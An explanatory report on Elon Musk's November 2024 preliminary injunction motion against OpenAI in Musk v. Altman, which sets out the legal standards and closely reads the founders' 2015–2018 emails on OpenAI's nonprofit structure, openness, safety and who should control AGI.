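# Elon Musk's November 2024 injunction motion against OpenAI and the founders' early emails

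## What did Musk ask the court to stop, and how did the emails come into the case?

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit in federal court in Oakland, California, over whether OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, may turn from a charity into a business. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and says he was its largest early donor, filed the suit in August 2024. On 29 November 2024, he and two co-plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids certain conduct until a lawsuit is decided. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the request on 4 March 2025, and a jury decided against Musk in May 2026. During the case, both sides made public many emails and text messages, dating back to 2015, in which the founders discussed OpenAI's purpose and who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI able to outperform humans.

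### OpenAI and the people in the case

The founders incorporated OpenAI as a nonprofit in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later. Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, co-chaired the board. Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe to be chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to be chief scientist. Shivon Zilis began advising OpenAI in 2016 and carried messages between Musk and the others during their disputes of 2017 and 2018. She later joined the board and left in March 2023.

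Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept giving money until September 2020. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), the fullest statement of his side's case, the plaintiffs say he gave more than $44 million in cash and also paid the rent on its San Francisco office.

In March 2019, a year after Musk's departure, Altman and Brockman launched a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round the multiple was 100, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI moved most of its staff into the new company.

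Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and, according to the plaintiffs, obtained the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. From September 2020 it also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence excludes AGI, and the nonprofit's board decides when OpenAI has reached AGI. By late 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion.

Two people linked the companies' boards. The investor Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director since 2017, also sat on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, took a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, just after the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. Microsoft gave up that seat in July 2024 while antitrust regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

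Musk was suing as a donor who said OpenAI had misused his gifts, but by then he also owned a competitor. He had started xAI in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. xAI's chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs alleged that xAI and OpenAI sought money from the same investors.

### From the first suit to the motion

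Musk first sued in a California state court in early 2024. He claimed OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" by keeping GPT-4, then its most advanced model, for private profit. Fortune (2024) reported that March that OpenAI had called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk withdrew the suit in June.

He sued again on 5 August 2024, in federal court and as sole plaintiff. His *Complaint* (2024) opened with a claim of promissory fraud, which means making a promise without intending to keep it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024) quoted his central allegation, that Altman and the other defendants had "intentionally courted and deceived" him to get his money.

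On 14 November Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, replaced that document with the amended complaint. It added Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs and Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton as defendants. It also named California's attorney general as a defendant, because one of the claims required his participation and he had not agreed to join as a plaintiff. The complaint contained 26 claims, including breach of contract, antitrust violations and racketeering.

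Fifteen days later the same lawyers filed the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024). They identified three turning points in OpenAI's history: its founding as a charity in 2015 on Altman's promises to Musk, Microsoft's change from partner to what they called a co-conspirator, and the events of October 2024. That month OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to the plaintiffs, Altman and OpenAI, acting with Microsoft, accepted money only from investors who agreed not to fund OpenAI's competitors, and they mentioned xAI by name. The lawyers called this the "Fund No Competitors" edict.

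The plaintiffs' evidence for the alleged edict against funding OpenAI's competitors came mostly from newspapers. Their amended complaint made the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they believe something but lack first-hand knowledge of it, and quoted a Financial Times article of 3 October 2024. The article opened by reporting that OpenAI had "asked" investors to avoid rival start-ups. But it also quoted an unnamed person with knowledge of the deal, who described something close to a condition, in which OpenAI would give investors an allocation and in return they could not commit to competitors. Altman later denied in a declaration to the court that any such condition existed.

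The second reason for urgency was the restructuring. The plaintiffs wrote that OpenAI had announced a plan to become fully for-profit at the same time as it announced the funding round. They alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had hired investment banks to negotiate the size of Microsoft's stake, and that the conversion had to be finished within two years. They argued that undoing the conversion after a trial would be far harder than pausing it.

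### The four requests

The motion relied on only a few of the 26 claims, those Musk's lawyers thought they could support from the public record alone. The lawyers asked for four prohibitions that would last until the case ended. Each was worded broadly, covering any action "for the purpose of, or tending to have the effect of" the forbidden result.

1. The defendants were not to make, enforce or further agreements against investing in OpenAI's competitors. Musk and xAI sought this under the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute. They called the alleged edict a group boycott, meaning an agreement among competitors to cut a rival off from something it needs, in this case capital.
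2. Microsoft and OpenAI were not to share directors, or to benefit from sensitive information that had passed between them through shared directors. One person serving as director or officer of two competing companies is an interlocking directorate, which the Clayton Act, another antitrust statute, forbids. Hoffman and Templeton had both left OpenAI's board before the motion, so this request concerned future appointments and whatever the two had already learned.
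3. The defendants were not to further the conversion of the nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise, or to transfer any material assets, intellectual property included. Musk alone brought this claim. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property for the charitable purpose for which it was given.
4. The defendants were not to cause the nonprofit to do business with any company in which one of them had a material financial interest. Musk and Zilis sought this on the nonprofit's behalf, as former members of it. They accused Altman of self-dealing, which is a charity's transaction in which one of its own directors has a material financial interest, and listed deals with companies such as Reddit and Stripe in which he held shares.

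The fourth request also covered OpenAI's own for-profit companies, which the plaintiffs counted among the businesses in which the defendants had an interest. In the body of the motion, they asked the judge to stop those companies from accepting further funding. The plaintiffs had alleged elsewhere that OpenAI was on course to lose $5 billion in 2024, and the order would have barred it from raising new investment for as long as the case lasted, which might be years. They described this as preserving the status quo, and the only harm to the defendants they acknowledged was "some delay in their corporate restructuring".

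### What the plaintiffs had to show

A judge who grants a preliminary injunction does so before there has been a trial, and often before the parties have exchanged much evidence, so the bar is high. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a Supreme Court decision of 2008, plaintiffs must establish four things:

- they are likely to succeed on the merits, meaning that they will probably win the underlying claim;
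- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money awarded after a trial could not repair;
- the balance of equities, a comparison of what each side stands to lose, tips in their favour;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepts a looser alternative, set out in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011). Plaintiffs who cannot show that they will probably win may instead raise "serious questions going to the merits", but the balance of hardships must then tip *sharply* towards them. The other two requirements still apply, so a plaintiff with a strong legal argument but no irreparable harm loses under either version.

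Musk's lawyers claimed to meet both standards. Gonzalez Rogers set out the same two standards in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) and added the Ninth Circuit's minimum requirement. However much harm plaintiffs show, they must also have at least a fair chance of success or raise questions serious enough to require litigation. She also remarked that the plaintiffs were seeking "the ultimate relief of the case" on a cursory record.

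### How the emails became public

Musk's lawyers attached the founders' early emails to the amended complaint, two weeks before the injunction motion, though people often describe them as exhibits to the motion. The emails are among the complaint's first twenty exhibits. Later exhibits include OpenAI's incorporation papers and bylaws and the Financial Times article (exhibit 25).

The motion took the emails from the amended complaint, citing its paragraphs and exhibits. Musk's lawyers could do this because the complaint was "verified", meaning the plaintiffs had sworn to its contents. They quoted one email at length, in which Musk demanded on 20 September 2017 that the others either leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. They also cited Altman's founding proposal of June 2015.

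The plaintiffs filed 23 other exhibits with the motion itself, including press reports on the funding round and on staff departures, an interview with Microsoft's chief executive, recordings and transcripts of Hoffman speaking in public, Templeton's profile on Microsoft's website, a Microsoft securities filing, and six exhibits of Musk's public statements that OpenAI had betrayed its charter. Most of this material supported the antitrust requests. The early emails mattered mainly to the third request, because it was the only one that required the plaintiffs to prove what Musk had been promised when he gave his money.

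OpenAI released messages of its own on its website rather than through the court. It published the first group in March 2024, in response to Musk's state suit, and the second in December 2024, after he filed the injunction motion.

| Period | Musk's side attached to the amended complaint | OpenAI published on its website |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman's first proposals to Musk (May and June); drafts of the launch announcement (December) | An exchange about OpenAI's legal structure (20 November) |
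| 2016 | Emails on pay, on sharing research and on Microsoft's offer of computing power | An exchange on research plans and the rival laboratory DeepMind (19 February) |
| 2017 | Zilis's notes on the for-profit negotiations (28 August); a letter from Sutskever and Brockman, with Musk's reply (20 September) | Sutskever's memo on what building AGI would require (12 July); texts between Zilis and Brockman (July and September); Musk's proposal for board seats (13 September) |
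| 2018 | Emails on an abandoned plan to sell a cryptocurrency (January); the draft of OpenAI's Charter (April) | Brockman's plan for the next three years (31 January); Musk's estimate of OpenAI's chances (26 December) |
| 2019 and later | Altman's draft announcement of the capped-profit company (March 2019) | Texts between Musk and Altman about OpenAI's valuation (October 2022) |

Each side chose emails that helped its case. Musk's lawyers wanted the assurances that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, while OpenAI wanted evidence that Musk had himself favoured a for-profit company and had asked to control it. But Musk's own exhibits include the letter in which Sutskever and Brockman objected to his control over AGI, probably the most damaging document for him in either set, because his lawyers needed the reply he sent nine minutes later. Another conversation is split between the two releases.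 Musk's side attached his email of 31 January 2018 about OpenAI falling behind Google, but only OpenAI published Brockman's long answer from the same evening. OpenAI also blacked out passages in several of its messages, leaving gaps in some exchanges that neither release fills.

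## What did the founders agree about OpenAI's mission in 2015 and 2016?

Musk's case depends on promises he says the other founders made before he gave his money. In his first suit he claimed to have donated on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit "irrevocably dedicated to creating safe, open-source AGI for public benefit", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024) quoted him. That amounts to promises to remain a nonprofit, publish the technology and put safety first. Fortune reported that by October 2024 he had produced no written "Founding Agreement" and argued that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation reflected the agreement. The early messages are therefore the main evidence of what the founders told each other.

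### Altman's proposals

In the amended complaint, Musk says he tried and failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI laboratories, and began hosting dinners to discuss how to counter Google. In March 2015 Altman asked him to help draft an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI.

On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He said it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", and that the staff could earn start-up-like rewards if the project worked. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation."

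Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June, in five points, which the newsletter Internal Tech Emails later reprinted in *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*:

1. The lab would create "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", a distributed future that Altman thought the safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement".
2. It would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View.
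3. Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and where the meaning of that was unclear, "the 5 of us would decide". Researchers would get a salary and Y Combinator shares, so that their gains did not depend on what they built. The group would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back.
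4. Musk might visit about once a month, or at least support the lab in public, which would help recruitment.
5. Altman would publish the letter on regulation once the lab was under way, with or without Musk's signature.

Musk answered that night: "Agree on all."

Musk's lawyers attached both the May and the June emails, and they treat this reply as the moment he agreed to join. But in the amended complaint, they quote the sentence about ownership only up to "for the good of the world", omitting the clause that let five people settle unclear cases. They also omit the line about openness. The omitted parts show that Musk had agreed to a foundation whose governors would use their own judgment about what to do with the technology and how much of it to release.

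The five-person board never came about. In October, Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million and that the two of them be the first members of a "Safety Board", which he called the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to pay for something that went in the wrong direction. Field summarised the exchange, which became public only at the 2026 trial, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

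By 20 November Altman had a more definite plan, a Delaware nonprofit with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board and two outsiders to join later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Musk did not comment on this requirement, but he objected that the lab sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator and that paying people partly in Y Combinator stock muddied their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote. A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders.

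The proposed veto may never have been adopted. OpenAI sent its bylaws to California's attorney general in August 2017 with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The bylaws' table of contents lists no article or section on releasing technology.

OpenAI published the C corp email in December 2024, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), as proof that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. He had, but in another email from November 2015, which Field also describes, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a charity under the US tax code) with a "crystal clear focus" on spreading strong AI widely. He expected it to eventually earn more than it spent and to keep the surplus as reserves. Field doesn't give the day of this email, but in it Musk mentions a good call with Brockman and suggests the name "Freemind", and Brockman's email of 22 November refers to both a call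 and a search for names. Musk therefore seems to have come round to a pure charity within days of suggesting a company.

### The billion dollars and the launch text

Brockman's email of 22 November included a draft of the public announcement. The founders had planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied that this figure would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and told them to announce a $1 billion commitment. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote. OpenAI released Musk's reply in March 2024. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), which included it, also reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

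OpenAI went further in its counterclaims (2025), alleging that Musk had "pledged $1 billion". In his email, Musk had offered to make up a shortfall, which is a large promise but not a pledge of the full amount. The founders do not seem to have budgeted for a billion either. In February 2016, according to a later version of Field's list, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million a year from other donors. The total was $105 million, and Musk had earlier called about that sum too small to announce.

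On 8 December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs, an hour apart. Musk's lawyers attached these.

| | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Text published on 11 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" | the same words | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| Spreading AI | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | almost the same words | AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
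| Power | AI's power "not overly concentrated" | AI not "concentrated in the hands of the few" | no equivalent phrase |
| Warning to recruits | low pay | low pay | difficult work |

The two men barely disagreed. Neither draft mentioned safety or publishing research; both were added later. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reproduces the published version with the word "safely". The current version of OpenAI's own page, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), does not include the word. OpenAI also wrote that it would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish and that it would share its patents, "if any", with the world. Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent, which is some reason not to read it as a contract.

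In its certificate of incorporation, filed the same day as the drafts, OpenAI stated that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and that it did not exist for anyone's private gain. It also declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes.

### What "open" meant

The founders' argument for spreading AI's power began with Altman's premise that someone would build AGI regardless of what they did. They thought the first company to build it might dominate everyone else, and that DeepMind was the most likely to be that company. Musk explained "Freemind" as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". On launch day, Altman reported a rumour that DeepMind would make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

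Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote to Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the danger. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. As head of the leading rival, Hassabis had an interest in whether AI was open-sourced. OpenAI blacked out his name when it released the exchange in March 2024, but the trial exhibit, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints, names him.

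Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever conceded much of the point. He explained that the essay was about a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in AI capability. He argued that if one happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that published everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI, which would then take off. OpenAI should therefore start "being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

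Five minutes later Musk replied: "Yup."

In its March 2024 post, OpenAI inferred that Musk had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". That inference is fair, but the post's quotation omits the clause about recruitment, in which Sutskever said OpenAI should share everything in the short and perhaps medium term. The only reason Sutskever gave for sharing less later was danger, and nothing in the exchange concerns secrecy to protect revenue.

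Brockman took the same position in March, when a fact-checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. In his draft answer, which Musk's side attached, he said that this was best in the short term, but that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He said OpenAI would give away the *benefits* in all cases. Asked whether putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection, he said that many agents of roughly equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, and added that OpenAI did not have all the answers. Musk approved both replies, writing "Sounds good."

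Brockman's balance of power depends on that rough equality. In a hard takeoff, one system pulls so far ahead of the rest that nobody can check it. The founders had noticed this problem by January 2016, but in these messages they didn't settle how OpenAI would know when to stop publishing, or who would decide.

### DeepMind, Microsoft and doubts about the nonprofit

Musk's fear of DeepMind grew during 2016. In a 19 February email that OpenAI released, he said the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10%. Sutskever replied that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas. Three days later, in an exchange about salaries that Musk's side attached to a court filing, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".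 He told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

Musk's clearest statement of purpose, also among his exhibits, is an email he sent to his aide Sam Teller on 27 April 2016. The New York Times had asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". Musk wrote that many people should share AI's power and that no single company or person should control it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." Sutskever and Brockman used much the same principle against him in 2017.

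In May, Brockman told Musk how he planned to reassure Google's policy staff, who worried that OpenAI would turn the public against closed-source AI. He would tell them that it was "fine to make money off this stuff" and that OpenAI might have revenue of its own one day. Musk's only recorded reply was to ask who at Google had called.

In September, Altman sent Musk draft terms from Microsoft, which Musk's lawyers attached to the motion. OpenAI would get $60 million of computing for $10 million over three years. In return, it would evaluate Microsoft's software tools and "evangelize" them to other developers. Musk wrote that this made him "feel nauseous". He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time without a contract, with either side free to end the arrangement at any time. Altman said Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion clause. Four days later, Teller reported a revised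 offer of $50 million with no strings attached, and Musk accepted, provided Microsoft did not use it in "active messaging". These emails show Musk guarding OpenAI's independence by objecting to obligations and advertising, but he did not object in principle to taking a large company's help.

By December Musk also had doubts about OpenAI's nonprofit structure. He emailed colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up with DeepMind. He wrote that making it a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the sense of urgency was lower. Field lists this email among the trial exhibits.

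### Three promises, read against the texts

**Staying a nonprofit.** OpenAI's only firm commitment on this point was in its certificate of incorporation, which permanently dedicated its property to charitable purposes and barred any director or other private person from benefiting from its income or assets. These terms are Musk's best argument, because they already bound OpenAI when donors began giving. The form it sent to California gives 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets. OpenAI's best argument is that the certificate restricts what happens to the property and does not mention subsidiaries. A charity can own a business, and Musk had suggested a company alongside the nonprofit. No one promised in these messages that OpenAI would never create one. Musk did not explicitly demand that it continue as a nonprofit until September 2017, after he had given millions.

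The founders hedged nearly everything they said about publishing the technology, with phrases such as "seek to", "when applicable" and "strongly encouraged". They pledged more firmly to share any patents OpenAI obtained. The Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that in 2016 OpenAI also told the US tax authority that sharing research was "central to the mission" and that it would release software under open-source licences. But in the same filing it said it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. It is very hard to find a promise to open-source AGI itself in these texts, and Musk's "Yup" in reply to Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email about becoming less open is strong evidence against one.

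Musk has a narrower and much better argument. Whenever the founders gave a reason for withholding research, it was safety. OpenAI wrote on an early version of its mission page that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but that it expected to develop formal processes for keeping dangerous technology private. If the founders agreed to this, OpenAI could close a model because it was dangerous but not to protect sales. OpenAI can reply that this was a description of policy on a website, and that the two motives are difficult to separate in practice.

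**Putting safety first.** Altman explicitly proposed this and Musk agreed, so it has the clearest support of the three. It is also the vaguest, because nobody wrote down what a "first-class requirement" would oblige the lab to do, how much it should spend or what would count as a breach. The most concrete version was the board's veto over dangerous releases, which Musk's reply did not address. The certificate in OpenAI's registration papers, stamped 8 December 2015, does not mention safety. Field quotes different wording that refers to developing AI "safely", but the stamped copy does not contain it. The interpretation most favorable to Musk is that safety was the reason for the whole project, so any later choice of profit over caution betrayed it. OpenAI can answer that the founders also meant to reach AGI before Google, and let the people in charge judge how much caution that allowed.

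## Who was to control AGI, according to the messages from 2017 on?

In 2015 the founders left the hard decisions about AGI to a board that Musk and Altman co-chaired. That arrangement broke down in 2017, when they concluded that donations would not pay for AGI and began negotiating over who would own and run a company that could fund it.

### Why donations looked too small

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever argued to Musk for more hardware, saying that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until recently, extra machines had only let a lab run more experiments side by side, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and a competitive cluster now had to be 10 to 100 times larger. Musk replied that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

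On 12 July, Sutskever sent a longer memo, arguing that breakthroughs had historically come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of anything slower. Hardware therefore limits which ideas they can test. He wanted to increase the number of GPUs, the chips labs use to train AI models, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. This would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. After that, spending would have to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI. He thought AGI could be as little as six to eight years away.

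Musk could have paid the first year's bill. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he gave nearly $20 million in 2017, but $10 billion was about 500 times that amount. Sutskever also wanted exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a start-up the founders discussed merging with.

On 13 July Brockman texted Zilis about a meeting with Musk, who had said that a nonprofit was right early on but "may not be the right one now". OpenAI's counterclaims quote those words as Musk's, but they are Brockman's summary. Brockman and Sutskever agreed with Musk. Musk's own emails also suggest that he wanted a change. On 21 July he forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some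 unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's system beat top players at one-on-one Dota 2, a video game, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step and that this was "the triggering event".

### Musk's terms

On 28 August, Zilis sent Musk notes on Brockman and Sutskever's remaining concerns. They would accept him having nearly full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but wanted him to have less control if he spent less time. They insisted on an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Power over the company had to be distributed after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the other founders. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

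The talks went on anyway. According to OpenAI, Zilis texted Brockman on 4 September that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of the equity. OpenAI also says Musk said on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. That figure doesn't appear in any of Musk's messages released by either side.

On 13 September Musk emailed Sutskever a plan for the board. Holders of common stock would elect three directors, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. The first investors, dominated by Musk, would appoint four. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16 his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level".

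Whether his share would really fall depended on another of his rules, which required all but one of the existing directors to agree before anyone could join or leave the board. On a board of *n* directors, a new member would have needed *n* − 1 votes, but the directors Musk did not appoint would have had only *n* − 4. At least three of his four appointees would therefore have had to vote for every newcomer.

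| Directors at the time of the vote | Musk's share | Votes needed to add one | Votes the others have | Musk appointees who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 | 27% | 14 | 11 | 3 |

If Musk's appointees voted as he wished, nobody could have diluted his majority on the board without his consent. Any two directors could block a new one, so the other founders also had a veto, but it gave them much less power because a deadlock would have kept the board at seven, with Musk ahead by four votes to three.

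The rule also restrained Musk. One new director would have cost him his majority, a second would have put him in the minority, and he could not have removed either without nearly everyone's agreement. The plan therefore let him decide when to give up control but made that decision hard to reverse. He thought this would hardly matter in practice, since in his experience a single board vote was almost never pivotal.

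It is less clear what Musk's majority shareholding would have added. In the texts of 4 September, Zilis and Brockman wondered what power shares carried if "all the power rests with the board".

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI says Musk told him to. The registration became widely known only when OpenAI disclosed it in a court filing of 13 December 2024, described in Axios' *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk's lawsuit in court filing* (2024). Musk was questioned about these plans at the trial in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that the founders had considered giving him a majority interest and almost complete control.

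Altman told the jury, from memory, that the co-founders had asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, and that Musk had said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

### The "AGI dictatorship" letter

On 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman, titled "Honest Thoughts". The two wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment the day before when they realised they had been "careless in our thinking about the implications of control for the world". They said they had not thought seriously about what would follow if they succeeded, because doing so had seemed hubristic.

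They objected that Musk's proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said he did not want that, but they thought the negotiation had shown that control was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They therefore thought he might keep his control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended now. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it, and a threat to quit would no longer stop anyone. OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", which both they and Musk feared from Demis Hassabis, so they thought it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

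This is a good argument, and it doesn't require Musk to have been lying about his intentions, because it concerns what the structure permitted. The voting rule in his own email supports it. Its weak point is that Sutskever and Brockman wrote that "some other structure" would avoid the danger but did not describe one. They also credited the nonprofit's success to Altman, who had been a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and admitted that they were much worse at it themselves. If Musk left, Altman would also lack such a counterbalance.

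They had doubts about Altman too. He also wanted to be chief executive, and his stated reasons kept changing. They told him they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgments and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

They also wrote that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and hadn't pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They were now willing to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable". But in a private note that Fortune (2026) dates to the same month, Brockman called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". So Brockman was thinking about money as well as principle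 when he objected to Musk's control. That doesn't make the objection wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the letter as a complete account of his motives.

### Musk's reply, and how his lawyers used it

Musk answered at 2:17: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." They should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay", since otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. "Discussions are over." At 3:08 he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman replied the next morning: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" (In OpenAI's copy of the thread all three replies carry the time 2:17. The later times come from the court exhibit.)

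The *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* introduces Musk's email as his response when "Altman and Brockman later proposed converting OpenAI to a for-profit enterprise". This is misleading, because Musk was replying to Sutskever and Brockman, who had just objected to his control of a for-profit company that all four men were negotiating over. Altman had not yet written anything in the thread, and Birchall had registered a company for the purpose only five days earlier. Musk's lawyers are right that Brockman and Sutskever wanted a for-profit and that Musk plainly told them to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or leave, but he did so after his own for-profit plan had met resistance.

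The lawyers also wrote that Altman and Brockman responded with a "firm commitment that OpenAI remain a non-profit". Musk had asked for a firm commitment "to stay". He most likely meant that Brockman and Sutskever should promise to stay at OpenAI, since he had just offered them the choice of leaving. Zilis seems to have understood it that way. On 22 September she told Musk that the two would like to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they "won't go off doing something else". Later that day she reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit".

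Musk therefore received assurances, and his lawyers say he relied on them in donating at least another $10.275 million. But the assurances in these emails describe what the others wanted at the time, and nobody wrote that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm.

### Tesla, the coin offering and Musk's departure

Zilis also wrote in her second note of 22 September that Altman had "lost a lot of trust" in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. He was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. It bothered him that they had kept the whole staff informed. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

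According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis relayed in early October what Musk meant by commitment: two more board seats for him, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff away. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted. Some weeks later, OpenAI says, Musk called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident because it could never have raised enough money, and he began urging them to merge OpenAI with Tesla.

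The founders' next idea was an initial coin offering (ICO), the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. In the amended complaint, Musk's lawyers call this "scam-worthy" and say that Musk "shot down" Altman's proposal. OpenAI says Musk first agreed to it, in mid-January 2018, as a way to raise $10 billion. The one email exchange from that period fits OpenAI's version better. On 21 January, Altman warned Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns about the ICO" and said he would consult the staff. Musk answered "Absolutely", with no sign of opposing the idea. Ten days later, Musk wrote that he had considered the ICO and would not support it, because OpenAI would lose its credibility.

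In the same email, of 31 January, Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only solutions he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both. He said his involvement would "drop to near zero" unless things improved.

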